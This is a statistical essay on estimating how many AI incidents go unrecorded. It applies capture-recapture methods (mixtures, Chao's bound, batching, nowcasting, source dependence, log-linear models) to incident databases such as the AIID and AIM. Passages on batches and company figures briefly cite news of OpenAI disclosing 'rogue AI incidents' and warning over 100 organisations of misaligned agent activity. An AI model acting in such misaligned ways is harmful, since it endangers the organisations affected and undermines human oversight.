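Holzmann and colleagues replied that the problem disappears if the analyst is willing to assume a particular family of distributions. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Their proof, mentioned in the previous section, covers mixtures with at most m classes in which each incident's detectability is above zero and constant over T occasions. These mixtures are identifiable if and only if:

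2m ≤ T

Counting the unknowns helps explain the condition. Besides N, a mixture with m classes has 2m − 1 unknowns, which are m detectabilities and m − 1 free shares. The counts of incidents captured once, twice and up to T times provide only T − 1 independent proportions to determine them. Holzmann and colleagues also proved that beta distributions are identifiable with three or more occasions.

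This result doesn't resolve Link's example. Four occasions are enough to identify N if we assume a two-class mixture or if we assume a beta distribution, but the two assumptions give different answers, 853 and 1,280. AIC can't tell us which is right, because both models fit perfectly. It favours the beta distribution only because that model has two unknowns besides N while the two-class model has three, and this difference isn't evidence about the missing incidents.

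The same condition applies when reporters replace occasions. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that a latent-class model in which every reporter has its own detectability in each class needs at least twice as many reporters as classes. With five reporters and three classes, the model is not identifiable, even though it has only 17 unknowns besides N and the data provide 30 independent proportions. The proof uses a special case in which all reporters are equally likely to capture incidents of the same class, so further restrictions on the detectabilities might permit more classes.

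Holzmann and colleagues suggested that analysts unwilling to assume a family of distributions might prefer nonparametric methods, which don't specify the distribution's form. Link objected that these methods also make assumptions. The popular jackknife, for example, extrapolates from the counts by assuming that the number of missed members shrinks in a particular way as occasions increase. Link noted that no finite mixture satisfies this assumption, and that a beta distribution does so only if its first parameter is a whole number. Few analysts who choose the jackknife would have reason to believe that their population satisfies it.

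### A lower bound from single and double captures

The data can set a minimum for the number of missing incidents, but not a maximum. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) gives a simple estimate of this minimum from the numbers of incidents captured once and twice, without assuming how detectability is distributed.

Let r be the odds p / (1 − p) for an incident with detectability p. Over T occasions, its chance of exactly one capture is T × r times its chance of none. Its chance of exactly two captures is r² × T(T − 1) / 2 times its chance of none. Adding up these chances over the population gives the expected counts:

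f₁ = T × f₀ × (average of r)

f₂ = T(T − 1) / 2 × f₀ × (average of r²)

Both averages are over the missed incidents, whose expected number is f₀. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so:

f₂ / [f₀ × T(T − 1) / 2] ≥ [f₁ / (f₀ × T)]²

Rearranging gives Chao's lower bound on the number missing:

f₀ ≥ (T − 1) / (2T) × f₁² / f₂

For the original 1,000 invented incidents, the bound is 0.4 × 194.2² / 79.6, or about 189. Adding the 375 captured incidents gives 564, which is well below the true total of 1,000 but above the one-class estimate of 439. The standard error of this sum is about 40, compared with about 700 for the two-class estimate. An analyst could therefore say with 95% confidence that there were at least about 500 incidents.

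Adding the 2,000 nearly invisible incidents raises the bound only from 564 to 594. The bound still holds, but it is now less than a fifth of the true total. The two sides of Chao's inequality are equal only when all the missed incidents are equally detectable, and the bound falls further below the truth as their detectability varies more.

If the records showed which incidents were conspicuous and which obscure, the analyst could calculate a bound for each group. For the original population, these bounds are 200 and 800, which add up to the true total. This supports Link's advice to measure the causes of unequal detectability where possible instead of assuming a distribution. An analyst could separate AI incidents by country, severity or type of harm, but differences in detectability within each group would still make the estimated total too low.

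In *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, Mao (2008) considers Link too pessimistic for saying that the counts provide essentially no information about the number missing. In Mao's example, researchers have observed 20,000 people who inject drugs in a city. Knowing that the city has at least 30,000 would help public health officials, even without an upper limit.

Mao also describes the sharpest lower bound, which is the smallest total consistent with the expected counts under some distribution of detectability. In Link's example it is 853, the same as the two-class estimate, while Chao's simpler formula gives 813. In a reply to Mao, Holzmann and Munk explain why the bound and the two-class estimate agree. When T is even, fitting a mixture with up to T/2 classes estimates the sharpest bound in large samples, even if the true distribution has more classes or is continuous.

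An analyst who doubts that AI incidents fall into two classes could still treat a two-class estimate from four occasions as an estimated minimum for the total. For the population of 3,000 invented incidents, the sharpest lower bound from five occasions is about 1,090, and even unlimited data of that kind could not raise it.

The model behind Chao's lower bound assumes independent samples and no variation except between individuals, according to *A Non-Parametric Estimation Method of the Population Size in Capture-Recapture Experiments* (Blasco-Moreno and Puig, 2025). But if editors discourage second reports of known incidents, f₂ is too small and the bound can exceed the true total.

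Missed matches have a similar effect, because each one makes an incident captured twice look like two incidents captured once. If this happened to half the incidents captured twice in the original population, f₁ would rise to 274 and f₂ would fall to 40. The supposed minimum would then be about 1,170, although only 1,000 incidents occurred.

### The assumption behind every estimate

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues treat the missing incidents as a missing-data problem. They divide any capture-recapture model into a description of the captured incidents and a rule that uses this description to calculate the probability that an incident escapes capture. Captured incidents can provide evidence about the description, but they cannot be used to test the rule, which is called the identifying assumption. The Lincoln-Petersen formula, for example, assumes that the two reporters are independent.

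Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argued that using the complete likelihood overcomes Link's problem. The complete likelihood covers both the proportions among captured incidents and the probability of capturing that many incidents in total. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues explain why this is not enough without an identifying assumption. The part for the total uses one number, the count of captured incidents, to estimate both N and the probability of escaping capture, and it is highest when no incidents are missing.

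They illustrate the consequences with records of civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists contained 4,400 deaths between them. Three lists came from separate sets of refugee interviews, and the fourth came from exhumation reports. The researchers compared two identifying assumptions:

| Identifying assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the interview lists are independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
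| The four lists have no highest-order interaction | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

Both models reproduce all 15 observed counts exactly, so a comparison of fit could not favour either of them.

The first estimate is equivalent to applying the Lincoln-Petersen formula to the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists. These lists recorded 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, so the formula gives 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691. To justify this, the researchers cite evidence that neither project tried to include or exclude witnesses from other projects, and that both interviewed people across similar areas.

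The second assumption is harder to judge. With three lists, it would mean that the odds ratio measuring the association between two of them is the same whether or not a death is on the third. With four lists, it concerns ratios of odds ratios. The researchers found no convincing reason to believe it, although the original analysis of the Kosovo lists had relied on it.

Latent-class models make the assumption even harder to examine. When there are enough lists to identify N, the model must imply some rule for calculating the missing share, but Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues write that nobody knows the rule explicitly. An analyst can judge whether AI incidents plausibly fall into two classes within which reporters are independent, but it is much harder to judge whether the resulting extrapolation to missing incidents is plausible.

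One alternative is a more limited assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) shows that the total can be estimated if two lists are independent among members that all the other lists missed, after allowing for measured characteristics. For AI incidents, an analyst might assume that the AIID and AIAAIC are independent among incidents that are missing from AIM and similar in country, severity and type of harm. This assumption is easier to discuss than one about ratios of odds ratios, but it still concerns some incidents that no database contains.

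Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that analysts should not produce an estimate if they can't justify an identifying assumption. That standard would rule out choosing a mixture for AI incidents merely because it fits well or has convenient software. A lower bound requires weaker assumptions, but the analyst still has to defend the assumptions that captures are independent and matching is accurate.

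### What priors do in a Bayesian fit

Bayesian analysis also needs an identifying assumption. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. If two explanations fit the data equally well, the choice between them still depends on the prior.

Suppose an analyst considers only Link's two distributions, gives each a prior probability of 50%, and uses the common prior for N, proportional to 1/N. The 650 incidents in the table would leave both probabilities at 50%, and the average estimate would be about 1,067, halfway between 853 and 1,280. If the analyst had started with a 90% probability for the two-class distribution, the incidents would leave that probability unchanged too, and the average would be 896.

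Priors can have the same influence less visibly. Manrique-Vallier's latent-class method, described in the previous section, allows many classes, and its standard software uses a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for each detectability. Under this prior, a class has only a 1% chance of having a detectability below 0.01 for any one reporter. An analyst who uses it therefore assumes that nearly invisible incidents are unlikely, but may have no evidence for that assumption.

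Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues tested the method on simulated populations with known totals. In one simulation, 90% of members were hard to detect and 10% were easy, and two lists together missed 70% of the population. They generated 200 data sets for each of three population sizes and set the number of classes to the correct value. The average estimate of the missing share was about 28%. The 95% intervals contained the true share at most 3% of the time, and they became narrower on average as the population grew from 2,000 to 100,000.

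With four lists, two classes are identifiable, and the method worked much better. Its 95% intervals contained the true share in 92% to 96% of data sets. With three lists, it also gave good estimates in large populations, although identifiability was not guaranteed. The researchers could not say how an analyst who didn't know the truth would recognise when the three-list estimates were good.

Adding a third class made the four-list results unreliable again. The intervals contained the true share in only 53% of data sets with 2,000 members and 70% of those with 100,000. This is worrying for AI incident data, which come from only a few databases and may include incidents with more than two levels of detectability.

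Priors matter less when the identifying assumption and the data together determine N well. The researchers analysed the Kosovo records with eight combinations of priors. The average estimates ranged from 9,353 to 9,766 when they assumed that two interview lists were independent, but from 12,694 to 18,500 when they assumed no highest-order interaction. Trying several priors can reveal a weakly determined total, but close agreement among the estimates doesn't show that the identifying assumption is true.

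### What changes in an open population

As with the possums in the previous section, a single capture in an open population can mean low detectability or a short stay. Suppose reporters capture 100 incidents once each over five quarters, 20 in each quarter. These could come from 200 short-lived incidents, each reportable in only one quarter with a detectability of 0.5. They could also come from 20,000 incidents that remain reportable throughout but have a detectability of 0.001 per quarter. The second group would produce only 0.2 repeat captures on average, so the quarterly histories from the two groups would look almost the same.

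Openness also invalidates Chao's bound, because incidents reportable in only one quarter can add to f₁ but not to f₂. Suppose 200 incidents are reportable in all five quarters and 800 are reportable in only one quarter each, all with a detectability of 0.5 per quarter while reportable. The expected counts are about 431 single captures (f₁) and 62.5 double captures (f₂). Chao's formula then gives a lower bound of about 1,780, although the true total is 1,000.

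Unequal detectability affects estimates of retention less than estimates of N, as Nichols and Pollock found for fossils. Link likewise reports early indications that it biases population size in open models much as it does in closed ones, but may affect survival estimates less. Nearly invisible incidents provide almost no repeat captures, so they barely change estimated retention among the incidents that reporters do capture. But Link also warns that changes in detectability over time might bias survival estimates.

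Having several independent reporters in each quarter can resolve part of the ambiguity. Suppose two equally thorough reporters made the 100 single captures in the example. If the incidents were short-lived, about 17 of the 100 would appear in both reporters' records for the same quarter. If they were nearly invisible, there would be almost no overlap. But that result would fit both 20,000 incidents with a detectability of 0.001 and 200,000 with a detectability of 0.0001.

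## Incidents and reports that arrive in batches

The Jolly-Seber model assumes that incidents are independent of one another. But a faulty software release can harm dozens of people in a week, and a newspaper investigation can reveal a dozen old cases in a day. The effect on an estimate depends on whether the incidents, the reports about them or the database records arrive together.

### Occurrence batches, news waves and backlogs

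An occurrence batch is a set of incidents with a common cause and similar dates, such as the harms from one faulty release. It raises the entry probability for its period. A model that assumes a steady entry rate will wrongly spread these incidents over the neighbouring periods.

A news wave is a set of reports that outlets publish close together, often because one shocking case has sent journalists looking for others. Suppose 250 incidents are reportable each quarter and reporters normally capture 40% of them, or 100. If a wave raises detectability to 60% for one quarter, they capture 150. An analyst who still assumed 40% would estimate 375 reportable incidents and might mistakenly conclude that harm had surged.

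A backlog is a set of older reports added to a database all at once. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives an example of how one builds up. The AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but its editors were waiting for a known misidentification before adding them as an incident.

Backlogs distort estimates most when the analyst dates captures by their entry into the database. Nine reports from different months, if entered together, would then count as a single capture. The retention estimate can also be too high. If the press covered an incident only in 2022, but one article entered the database that year and another in 2026, the incident would seem to have stayed reportable for four years.

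Company announcements can produce several of these effects at once. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered one group of incidents in September. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the new cases critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. If outsiders could not have learned of the incidents sooner, each group enters an open population together, even if its incidents happened months apart. The announcement also attracts reporters, so detectability rises in the same month.

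Some incidents occur in batches that never appear as batches in the data. Paeth and colleagues describe investigations that group vehicle accidents together without giving enough detail to tell them apart. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues attributed between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm to 12 AI Incident Database entries from 2025. An entry has one capture history however many people the system harmed, so a model of arrivals can't recover the separate events.

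### A mixture of arrival times

Matechou and colleagues developed a model for populations that arrive in groups, and applied it to sandpipers that reach a wetland in flocks. The basic Jolly-Seber model has a separate entry probability for each period. Their model builds these probabilities from several arrival groups, each with a normal distribution of arrival times. The share of the super-population that enters in period t is:

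b_(t−1) = Σ w_m × [F_m(t) − F_m(t − 1)]

Here w_m is the share of the super-population in arrival group m, and F_m(t) is the proportion of that group that has arrived by time t. The sum covers all groups. The first period also includes any earlier arrivals and the last includes any later ones, so the entry probabilities add up to 1.

In a hypothetical year, 70% of incidents belong to a broad group whose arrivals centre on the end of June, with a standard deviation of four months. The other 30% come from a faulty release, and their arrivals centre on the middle of September, with a standard deviation of half a month. September receives 8.2% of the broad group and 68.3% of the release group, so its entry probability is 0.7 × 0.082 + 0.3 × 0.683, or about 0.26. The two-group model has five unknowns (two means, two standard deviations and one free share), whereas a model with separate monthly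 probabilities would have 11.

The researchers didn't know how many flocks there were, so they used reversible-jump Markov chain Monte Carlo. This Bayesian method moves at random between models with different numbers of groups:

1. Make small changes to the shares, average arrival times and spreads of the current groups, and to the model's other unknowns.
2. Propose an extra group, which takes a random part of an existing group's share and draws its arrival time and spread from the prior distribution. Alternatively, propose deleting a group and giving its share to another.
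3. Accept or reject each proposal with a probability that depends on the fit to the data, the priors and how easily the algorithm could propose the reverse move.
4. Repeat many times. The fraction of time spent with ten groups estimates the probability that there are ten.

The resulting estimates average over the different numbers of groups, so their intervals include uncertainty about that number.

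The sandpiper study lasted 38 days in spring 2001, and the team sampled on 29 of them. On some days the team caught and marked birds, and on others it looked for marked birds and counted unmarked ones. The most probable number of arrival groups was ten, and there was a probability of over 90% that the number was between eight and 13. Using the same method, the team found at least two groups of birds with different lengths of stay. About 80% of birds had a low retention probability and 20% had a very high one. In data simulated from the two-group version, the average observed stay was 1.3 days for the low-retention group and about 10 days for the high-retention group.

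The estimated total was 61,715 birds, with a 95% interval from 53,818 to 71,778. An earlier analysis of the same data, with a separate entry parameter for each sample and one pattern of departure, had estimated 53,595. The flocks alone may not explain the increase, because the new model also allowed different lengths of stay. The two estimates are also not independent evidence, because the researchers centred their prior for the total on 55,000 to match the earlier result. The new model's ten arrival groups have 29 unknowns, one more than the 28 free entry parameters they replaced. The new model gave a smoother arrival pattern, with lower peaks on the four busiest dates.

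For AI incidents, the arrival groups could represent faulty releases, elections or waves of fraud. Matechou and colleagues note that a group's average arrival time can depend on measured variables, so an analyst could tie it to a known release date. A normal distribution would fit poorly because it is symmetrical and would place some incidents before the release that caused them. The researchers suggest using a gamma distribution instead, because it can start abruptly and have a long tail.

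The sandpiper model also used the number of nets and the hours they were open to predict detectability. This helped separate large catches due to more netting from those due to the arrival of a flock. An analyst of AI incidents would need a similar measure of effort, such as the number of active contributors each month. Without one, the analyst could mistake a news wave for an occurrence batch.

The researchers recaptured only five birds, so much of the information about the total probably came from the counts of unmarked ones. Incident databases also lack an equivalent count of cases they have not identified, though company figures sometimes come close. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent over 100 organisations notices of misaligned agent activity by 26 September. To use that number, an analyst would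 need to know what share of the affected organisations OpenAI had found and how many incidents each notice represented.

The model lets birds arrive at similar times but still treats them as independent. Birds were less likely to stay later in the season, but the model doesn't make a bird more likely to leave when others in its flock leave, or easier to catch when they are caught. Incidents from one faulty release may share a journalist, a lawsuit and a settlement, so reporters may discover them and lose interest in them together. The arrival formula doesn't widen the interval around N to allow for this.

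### Why the total can be right and the interval too narrow

In the invented example from the first section, database A holds 300 incidents, database B holds 200, and 60 are in both. Suppose B has one report per incident, and its 200 reports arrived in 20 batches of ten, with each batch coming from one contributor's search or one wave of news coverage. If each report still has a 30% chance of describing an incident in A, the expected overlap is still 60 and the estimate is still around 1,000.

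But reports in the same batch tend to be alike. Database A might hold eight incidents from one batch and none from the next, so the overlap depends heavily on which 20 batches B happened to receive. If any two reports in a batch have a correlation of 0.3 in whether A holds their incidents, the variance of the overlap is larger than for independent reports by the factor:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

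Here k is the batch size and ρ is the correlation. Each report contributes its own variance plus a covariance with each of the nine others in its batch. The 200 reports provide as much information as 200 / 3.7, or about 54, independent ones.

If the same factor applies to the variance of the estimate, the standard error rises from 97 to about 187, and the 95% interval widens from 830–1,210 to roughly 690–1,440. Ignoring the batches would give the narrower interval, which would contain the true total only about 69% of the time. Batching has a much smaller effect on bias. Dividing by a more variable overlap raises the average estimate from about 1% to about 3.5% above the true total.

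When batches differ in size, k becomes the sum of the squared batch sizes divided by the number of reports. Of the 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026, at least 15 came from one editor's search of the Kosovo press. If the other 133 were independent, k would be (15² + 133) / 148 = 2.4, and a correlation of 0.3 would give a factor of 1.4. One moderate batch has a limited effect, but the factor grows quickly if most entries come from a few people's searches.

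Draghici, Challenger and Bonner (2021), in *Understanding the impact of correlation within pair‐bonds on Cormack–Jolly–Seber models*, found the same pattern in simulations of an open population. For each setting, they generated 1,000 data sets of 200 animals, mostly in male-female pairs, over four sampling occasions. As the correlation between partners' survival rose, the average estimate of survival stayed accurate and the intervals kept the same width, but the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell to about 87%. If partners always lived or died together and were always recaptured together, 100 pairs would provide only as much information as 100 independent animals.

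Their model estimates survival, not population size, so it supports the argument about N only indirectly. The estimated total will also be biased low if publicity for a batch makes both A and B more likely to capture it, because the overlap between A and B will then be too large on average.

### Widening the interval

The usual correction is the variance inflation factor, written ĉ. The analyst fits the most general model available, calculates a goodness-of-fit statistic from the observed and predicted numbers of incidents with each capture history, and divides it by its degrees of freedom. Independent incidents give a value near 1. A statistic of 37 with 10 degrees of freedom gives 3.7, so the analyst multiplies every variance by 3.7 and every standard error by the square root of 3.7, about 1.9.

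With only two databases, the Lincoln-Petersen formula leaves no degrees of freedom, so ĉ can't be calculated. With more databases, a high ĉ may reflect unequal detectability instead of batches, and widening the interval doesn't correct the bias that unequal detectability causes. The goodness-of-fit statistic is also unreliable when the data are so sparse that the model predicts very few incidents for most capture histories.

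A low ĉ can also be misleading. When partners in the simulations had identical fates, the median ĉ was 2.00 for a model that treated both sexes alike, but between 0.93 and 1.03 for models with a separate survival or recapture probability for each sex. Draghici and colleagues explain that such models can't detect the duplication when the duplicates fall into different groups. Something similar could happen if an international investigation revealed one incident in each country and the analyst gave each country its own detectability. The model would seem to fit well, but the interval for the total across countries would be too narrow.

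Resampling whole batches does not require a goodness-of-fit statistic. The analyst draws batches at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Each batch keeps all its incidents and their full capture histories, and an incident that arrived alone counts as a batch of one. The analyst then re-estimates N and repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give a 95% interval.

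This method slightly understates the uncertainty because it resamples only captured incidents. Even without batches, resampling the 440 incidents in databases A and B would give a standard error of about 90 instead of 97. The method also works poorly when there are few batches or when one batch is much larger than the rest.

The hardest step is deciding which incidents belong together. A contributor's name and submission date can identify a backlog, but a news wave may involve many contributors. McGregor and colleagues proposed numbering variants under the incident they resemble, and those numbers would serve as labels for occurrence batches. If incidents from one release also appeared in several contributors' backlogs, the safest choice would be to merge the overlapping batches into one.

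### Event, publication and entry dates

Incidents that a database added at about the same time may have happened, or appeared in the press, far apart in time.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that monthly counts by report date had a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in its two case studies, autonomous vehicles and deepfakes. When the researchers counted the 75 vehicle incidents by event date, the variance was only 1.2 times the mean. Independent events at a steady rate would give a ratio of about 1, so the vehicle incidents were much less clustered than the reports about them. Part of the difference arises because the counts by report date include several reports about the same incident.

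The trend also reversed, with vehicle counts falling when grouped by report date but the expected number of incidents rising by about 44% every 37 months when grouped by event date. A capture-recapture model needs publication dates to assign captures to periods, but event dates are better for judging whether the incidents themselves happened close together.

### Why recent months look empty

Suppose the press eventually covers 100 of the incidents that happen each month. It covers half of these in the month they happen, another 25% a month later, 15% after two months and the last 10% after three. A copy of the data made at the end of June would contain 100 incidents from March, 90 from April, 75 from May and 50 from June. The monthly number of incidents would seem to have halved since March, although it had stayed the same.

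Nowcasting estimates the final count from incomplete recent data. The simplest correction divides each month's count by the share of its reports expected to have arrived by now, so June's 50 incidents become 50 / 0.5 = 100. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates that share from past delays between event and report. The researchers excluded records with negative delays or delays of over five years, typically 8% to 13% of the total. They fitted a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very long delays, because it had a lower AIC than the exponential and Weibull distributions.

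The correction applies to the most recent six months for vehicles and four months for deepfakes, periods that were chosen to cover about 95% of past delays. The average delay for vehicles was 170 days. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median was one day and the mean was 17 days, and 97.7% of the recorded incidents had a report within four months. The method multiplies the latest month's deepfake count by at most five so that a few early reports don't produce an implausible total. If three incidents were 10% of that month's eventual count, the corrected figure would be 15 instead of 30. If no reports had arrived yet, multiplication would leave the count at zero.

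Past reporting delays can be poor predictors of future ones. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often had delays of several years, and the researchers list delays that change over time as a subject for further work. The data also overrepresent short delays. An incident from 2024 that nobody discovers until 2027 can't appear in a 2025 copy of the database, so the share reported within four months is probably too high. Even a perfect correction for delays would leave out incidents that are never reported.

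Nowcasting can't simply be added to a Jolly-Seber analysis, because the extra incidents it estimates have no capture histories. It also corrects for the time between event and report, part of which may pass before an incident becomes reportable. For captures dated by publication, the analyst needs to know how long reports take to enter the database. Suppose 575 incidents are reportable in the latest quarter and reporters capture 40% of them, or 230. If only 60% of those captures have entered the database so far, the analyst's copy contains 138. Dividing 138 by a detectability of 0.4 gives an estimate of only 345 reportable incidents. Multiplying detectability by 0.6 gives 0.24, and 138 / 0.24 gives the correct total of 575. Leaving out the latest quarter would avoid the problem but discard the most recent evidence.

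### How AIM can split one incident into several

The OECD's AIM adds news articles to an event for four days. This includes the usual peak of coverage, but the OECD warns that AIM is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. An incident that returns to the news can therefore become several entries.

Suppose a hospital's AI system contributes to a death on 1 March, a regulator opens an inquiry on 20 March, and the family sues in June. The news service that supplies AIM may treat these as three events. AIM can merge events with similar summaries, but it writes each summary when it adds the event, so the summary from early March can't mention the inquiry or the lawsuit. If the June articles are mostly about the court case, AIM may not link them to the death in March.

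The press covered the incident in both the first and second quarters, so its correct quarterly history is 11. If AIM fails to merge the events, the analyst instead sees two incidents with the history 10 and one with the history 01. The split creates two extra incidents and removes the only recapture, so estimated retention and detectability will be too low and the estimated number of incidents will be too high.

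The effect can be large. In the invented Jolly-Seber quarter with 250 reportable incidents, reporters captured 100, of which 40 were repeats and 50 reappeared later. They missed 30 that they had captured before and would capture again. If splitting halved the 40, 50 and 30 to 20, 25 and 15, the formulas would give M = 20 + 100 × 15 / 25 = 80 and N = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400 instead of 250. Estimated detectability would fall from 0.4 to 0.25.

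To repair the histories, the analyst has to search, without a four-day limit, for earlier entries about the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) addresses a similar task for the AI Incident Database, where software links each newly submitted report to existing incidents with related content. For AIM, entries about lawsuits, inquiries and verdicts would be a good sample to check for splits, because these stories often appear long after the original harm.

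How often AIM splits incidents may also have changed over time. AIM adopted its current procedure in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older records to match. Until that work is complete, an analyst should check older and newer entries separately, since a change in splitting could be mistaken for a change in how long incidents stay reportable.

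## When reporting sources are not independent

Reporting sources are dependent when one source recording an incident changes the chance that another will record it. The estimated total is too low when databases copy incidents from each other, and too high when they avoid incidents that a rival has covered.

### How reporters influence one another

Some of the sharing between AI incident databases is recorded. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) counted how many of the 657 incidents in the AIID on 5 May 2024 came from each submitter. AIAAIC, which had 905 incidents in its own database, ranked sixth with 25. The AIID has more than doubled since then, so the current number may be quite different. Other contributors may also have found incidents on AIAAIC's site and submitted them under their own names.

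The effect of 25 copies depends on how many incidents the two databases share. With a hypothetical overlap of 50 incidents at that date, removing the copies from the AIID would have raised the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from about 11,900 to 22,900. With a hypothetical overlap of 400, the estimate would have risen only from about 1,490 to 1,530.

Two databases can be dependent even if neither copies from the other. Agarwal and Nene found that 53 of the AIID's reports came from Reuters, a news agency whose stories many newspapers print. If the AIID records an incident from one of those newspapers and AIM records it from another, both captures come from a single journalist's discovery.

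An editor who notices an incident in another database may search for press coverage of it and cite only those articles, which would make the entry look like an independent discovery. In the 2024 count, four named people had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, so one person's habit of checking another database could affect many entries.

Avoidance is harder to see because it leaves no record. For example, a newspaper may ignore a rival's exclusive. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes a related problem with records of violence. Victims who went to a campaigning organisation were unlikely to go to the state but likely to go to a church, so some overlaps would be too small and others too large. A worker who tells a campaign group about an AI failure may likewise avoid the regulator.

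### An odds ratio for two databases

A single number, the odds ratio θ, describes the dependence between two databases. Let n₁₁ be the number of incidents in both, n₁₀ the number only in A, n₀₁ the number only in B, and n₀₀ the number in neither. Then:

θ = (n₁₁ × n₀₀) / (n₁₀ × n₀₁)

This compares the odds that B captures an incident that A holds with the odds that B captures one that A missed. Rearranging gives the number of missing incidents:

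missing = θ × n₁₀ × n₀₁ / n₁₁

If the databases are independent, θ is 1 and the formula gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The table applies it to the invented population of 1,000 incidents from the first section, of which A and B both miss 560. In the second row, B copies from A 40 incidents that it had missed. In the third, B omits half of the incidents it would otherwise have shared with A.

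| | In both | Only in A | Only in B | Missing, assuming θ = 1 | True θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 | 240 | 140 | *560* | 1 |
| B copies | 100 | 200 | 140 | *280* | 2 |
| B avoids | 30 | 270 | 140 | *1,260* | 0.44 |

Multiplying each estimate by the true θ gives 560 again. But calculating θ requires n₀₀, which the analyst is trying to estimate, so θ has to come from outside the data.

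Unequal detectability also changes θ, even when neither reporter copies the other. In the earlier invented population of 200 conspicuous and 800 obscure incidents, two independent reporters share 52 incidents on average. Each reports 88 that the other misses, and both miss 772. The odds ratio is therefore 52 × 772 / (88 × 88), or about 5.2.

The counts alone (52 incidents on both lists, 88 only on A and 88 only on B) have at least two other explanations. There could be about 377 equally detectable incidents, recorded independently, or about 1,020 equally detectable incidents if B copied 38 of the 52 shared ones from A. An analyst with only two lists cannot distinguish copying from unequal detectability, however many incidents the lists contain.

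Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, derived a formula for the resulting error. For two lists and a large population, the Lincoln-Petersen total differs from the true total by the proportion:

p₀ × (1/θ − 1)

Here p₀ is the share of incidents that both lists missed. For a given odds ratio, dependence biases the estimate more when p₀ is larger. In the example, 0.772 × (1/5.2 − 1) is −0.62, so the estimate is 62% too low. If p₀ were only 10%, the same odds ratio would make the estimate 8% too low.

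### What a third database can reveal

Suppose that B has copied 40 incidents from A, as in the table, so that A holds 300, B holds 240 and they share 100. A third database, C, independently captures a quarter of all incidents. It holds 250, and shares 75 with A and 60 with B. The three pairs give these estimates:

- A and B: 300 × 240 / 100 = 720
- A and C: 300 × 250 / 75 = 1,000
- B and C: 240 × 250 / 60 = 1,000

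Copying has distorted the estimate from only one pair of reporters. But in the population of conspicuous and obscure incidents, every pair gives an estimate of about 377, because the same incidents are easy for all the reporters to find. A low estimate from just one pair is a reason to look for copying, though reporters that specialise in the same field can produce a similar pattern.

A finite mixture can account for dependence between reporters that arises because some incidents are easier to detect than others. It does this by dividing incidents into classes according to how detectable they are. It can't account for copying, which still links reporters A and B within each class.

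If a mixture's classes differ only in being easier or harder for every reporter to detect, the model cannot increase the overlap between A and B without also increasing their overlaps with C. A latent-class model with a separate detection probability for each reporter and class can account for copying by using one class for incidents that A and B always capture together. But four reporters support only two unrestricted classes, so conspicuous and obscure incidents would have to share the other class.

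### Log-linear models for three or more databases

A log-linear model instead gives each dependence between reporters its own term. For three databases, let a, b and c be the digits of a capture history. The model is:

log(expected count) = μ + α₁a + α₂b + α₃c + β₁₂ab + β₁₃ac + β₂₃bc + γabc

For the history 000, every term except μ is zero, so the expected number of missing incidents is e^μ. The α terms describe how thorough each database is. Each β is a two-way interaction, and e^β₁₂ is the odds ratio between A and B among incidents that C missed. The three-way interaction, γ, lets that odds ratio differ among incidents that C holds.

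The model has eight unknowns, but three databases supply only seven counts. In general, K databases require 2^K unknowns and supply one count fewer, so the analyst has to assume something. The usual choice is to set the highest-order interaction to zero, here γ. The estimate for three databases is then:

missing = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

In the copying example, the estimated number of incidents missing from all three databases is 25 × 150 × 105 × 140 / (75 × 50 × 35) = 420. Adding the 580 different incidents that the databases do contain gives an estimated total of 1,000, which is correct. The model corrects for the copying without any information about which incidents B copied.

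Modeling interactions between sources works less well when some incidents are easier to detect than others. In a population of 1,000 conspicuous and obscure incidents, three independent reporters would capture about 289. A model without interactions estimates a total of about 396. Adding all three two-way interactions raises the estimate to about 583, which is still too low because the model wrongly assumes that γ, the three-way interaction, is zero.

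More databases may not solve the problem. Binette and Steorts considered populations in which detectability follows a beta distribution and the lists together miss about three quarters of members. With three lists, an average detectability of 9% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points were enough to reduce the estimate to about half the true total. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made almost no further difference.

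### When few incidents appear in several databases

Log-linear estimates multiply and divide counts that may be very small. If no incident appears in all three databases, the formula above estimates that no incidents are missing. If no incident has the history 110, it divides by zero.

In records of modern slavery, few people may appear on more than one list. Binette and Steorts describe five such data sets. In one from the United Kingdom, 221 of 2,744 potential victims appeared on more than one list. In one from New Orleans, only 12 of 185 people did. Five lists form ten pairs, and 12 people are too few to usefully estimate an interaction for each pair.

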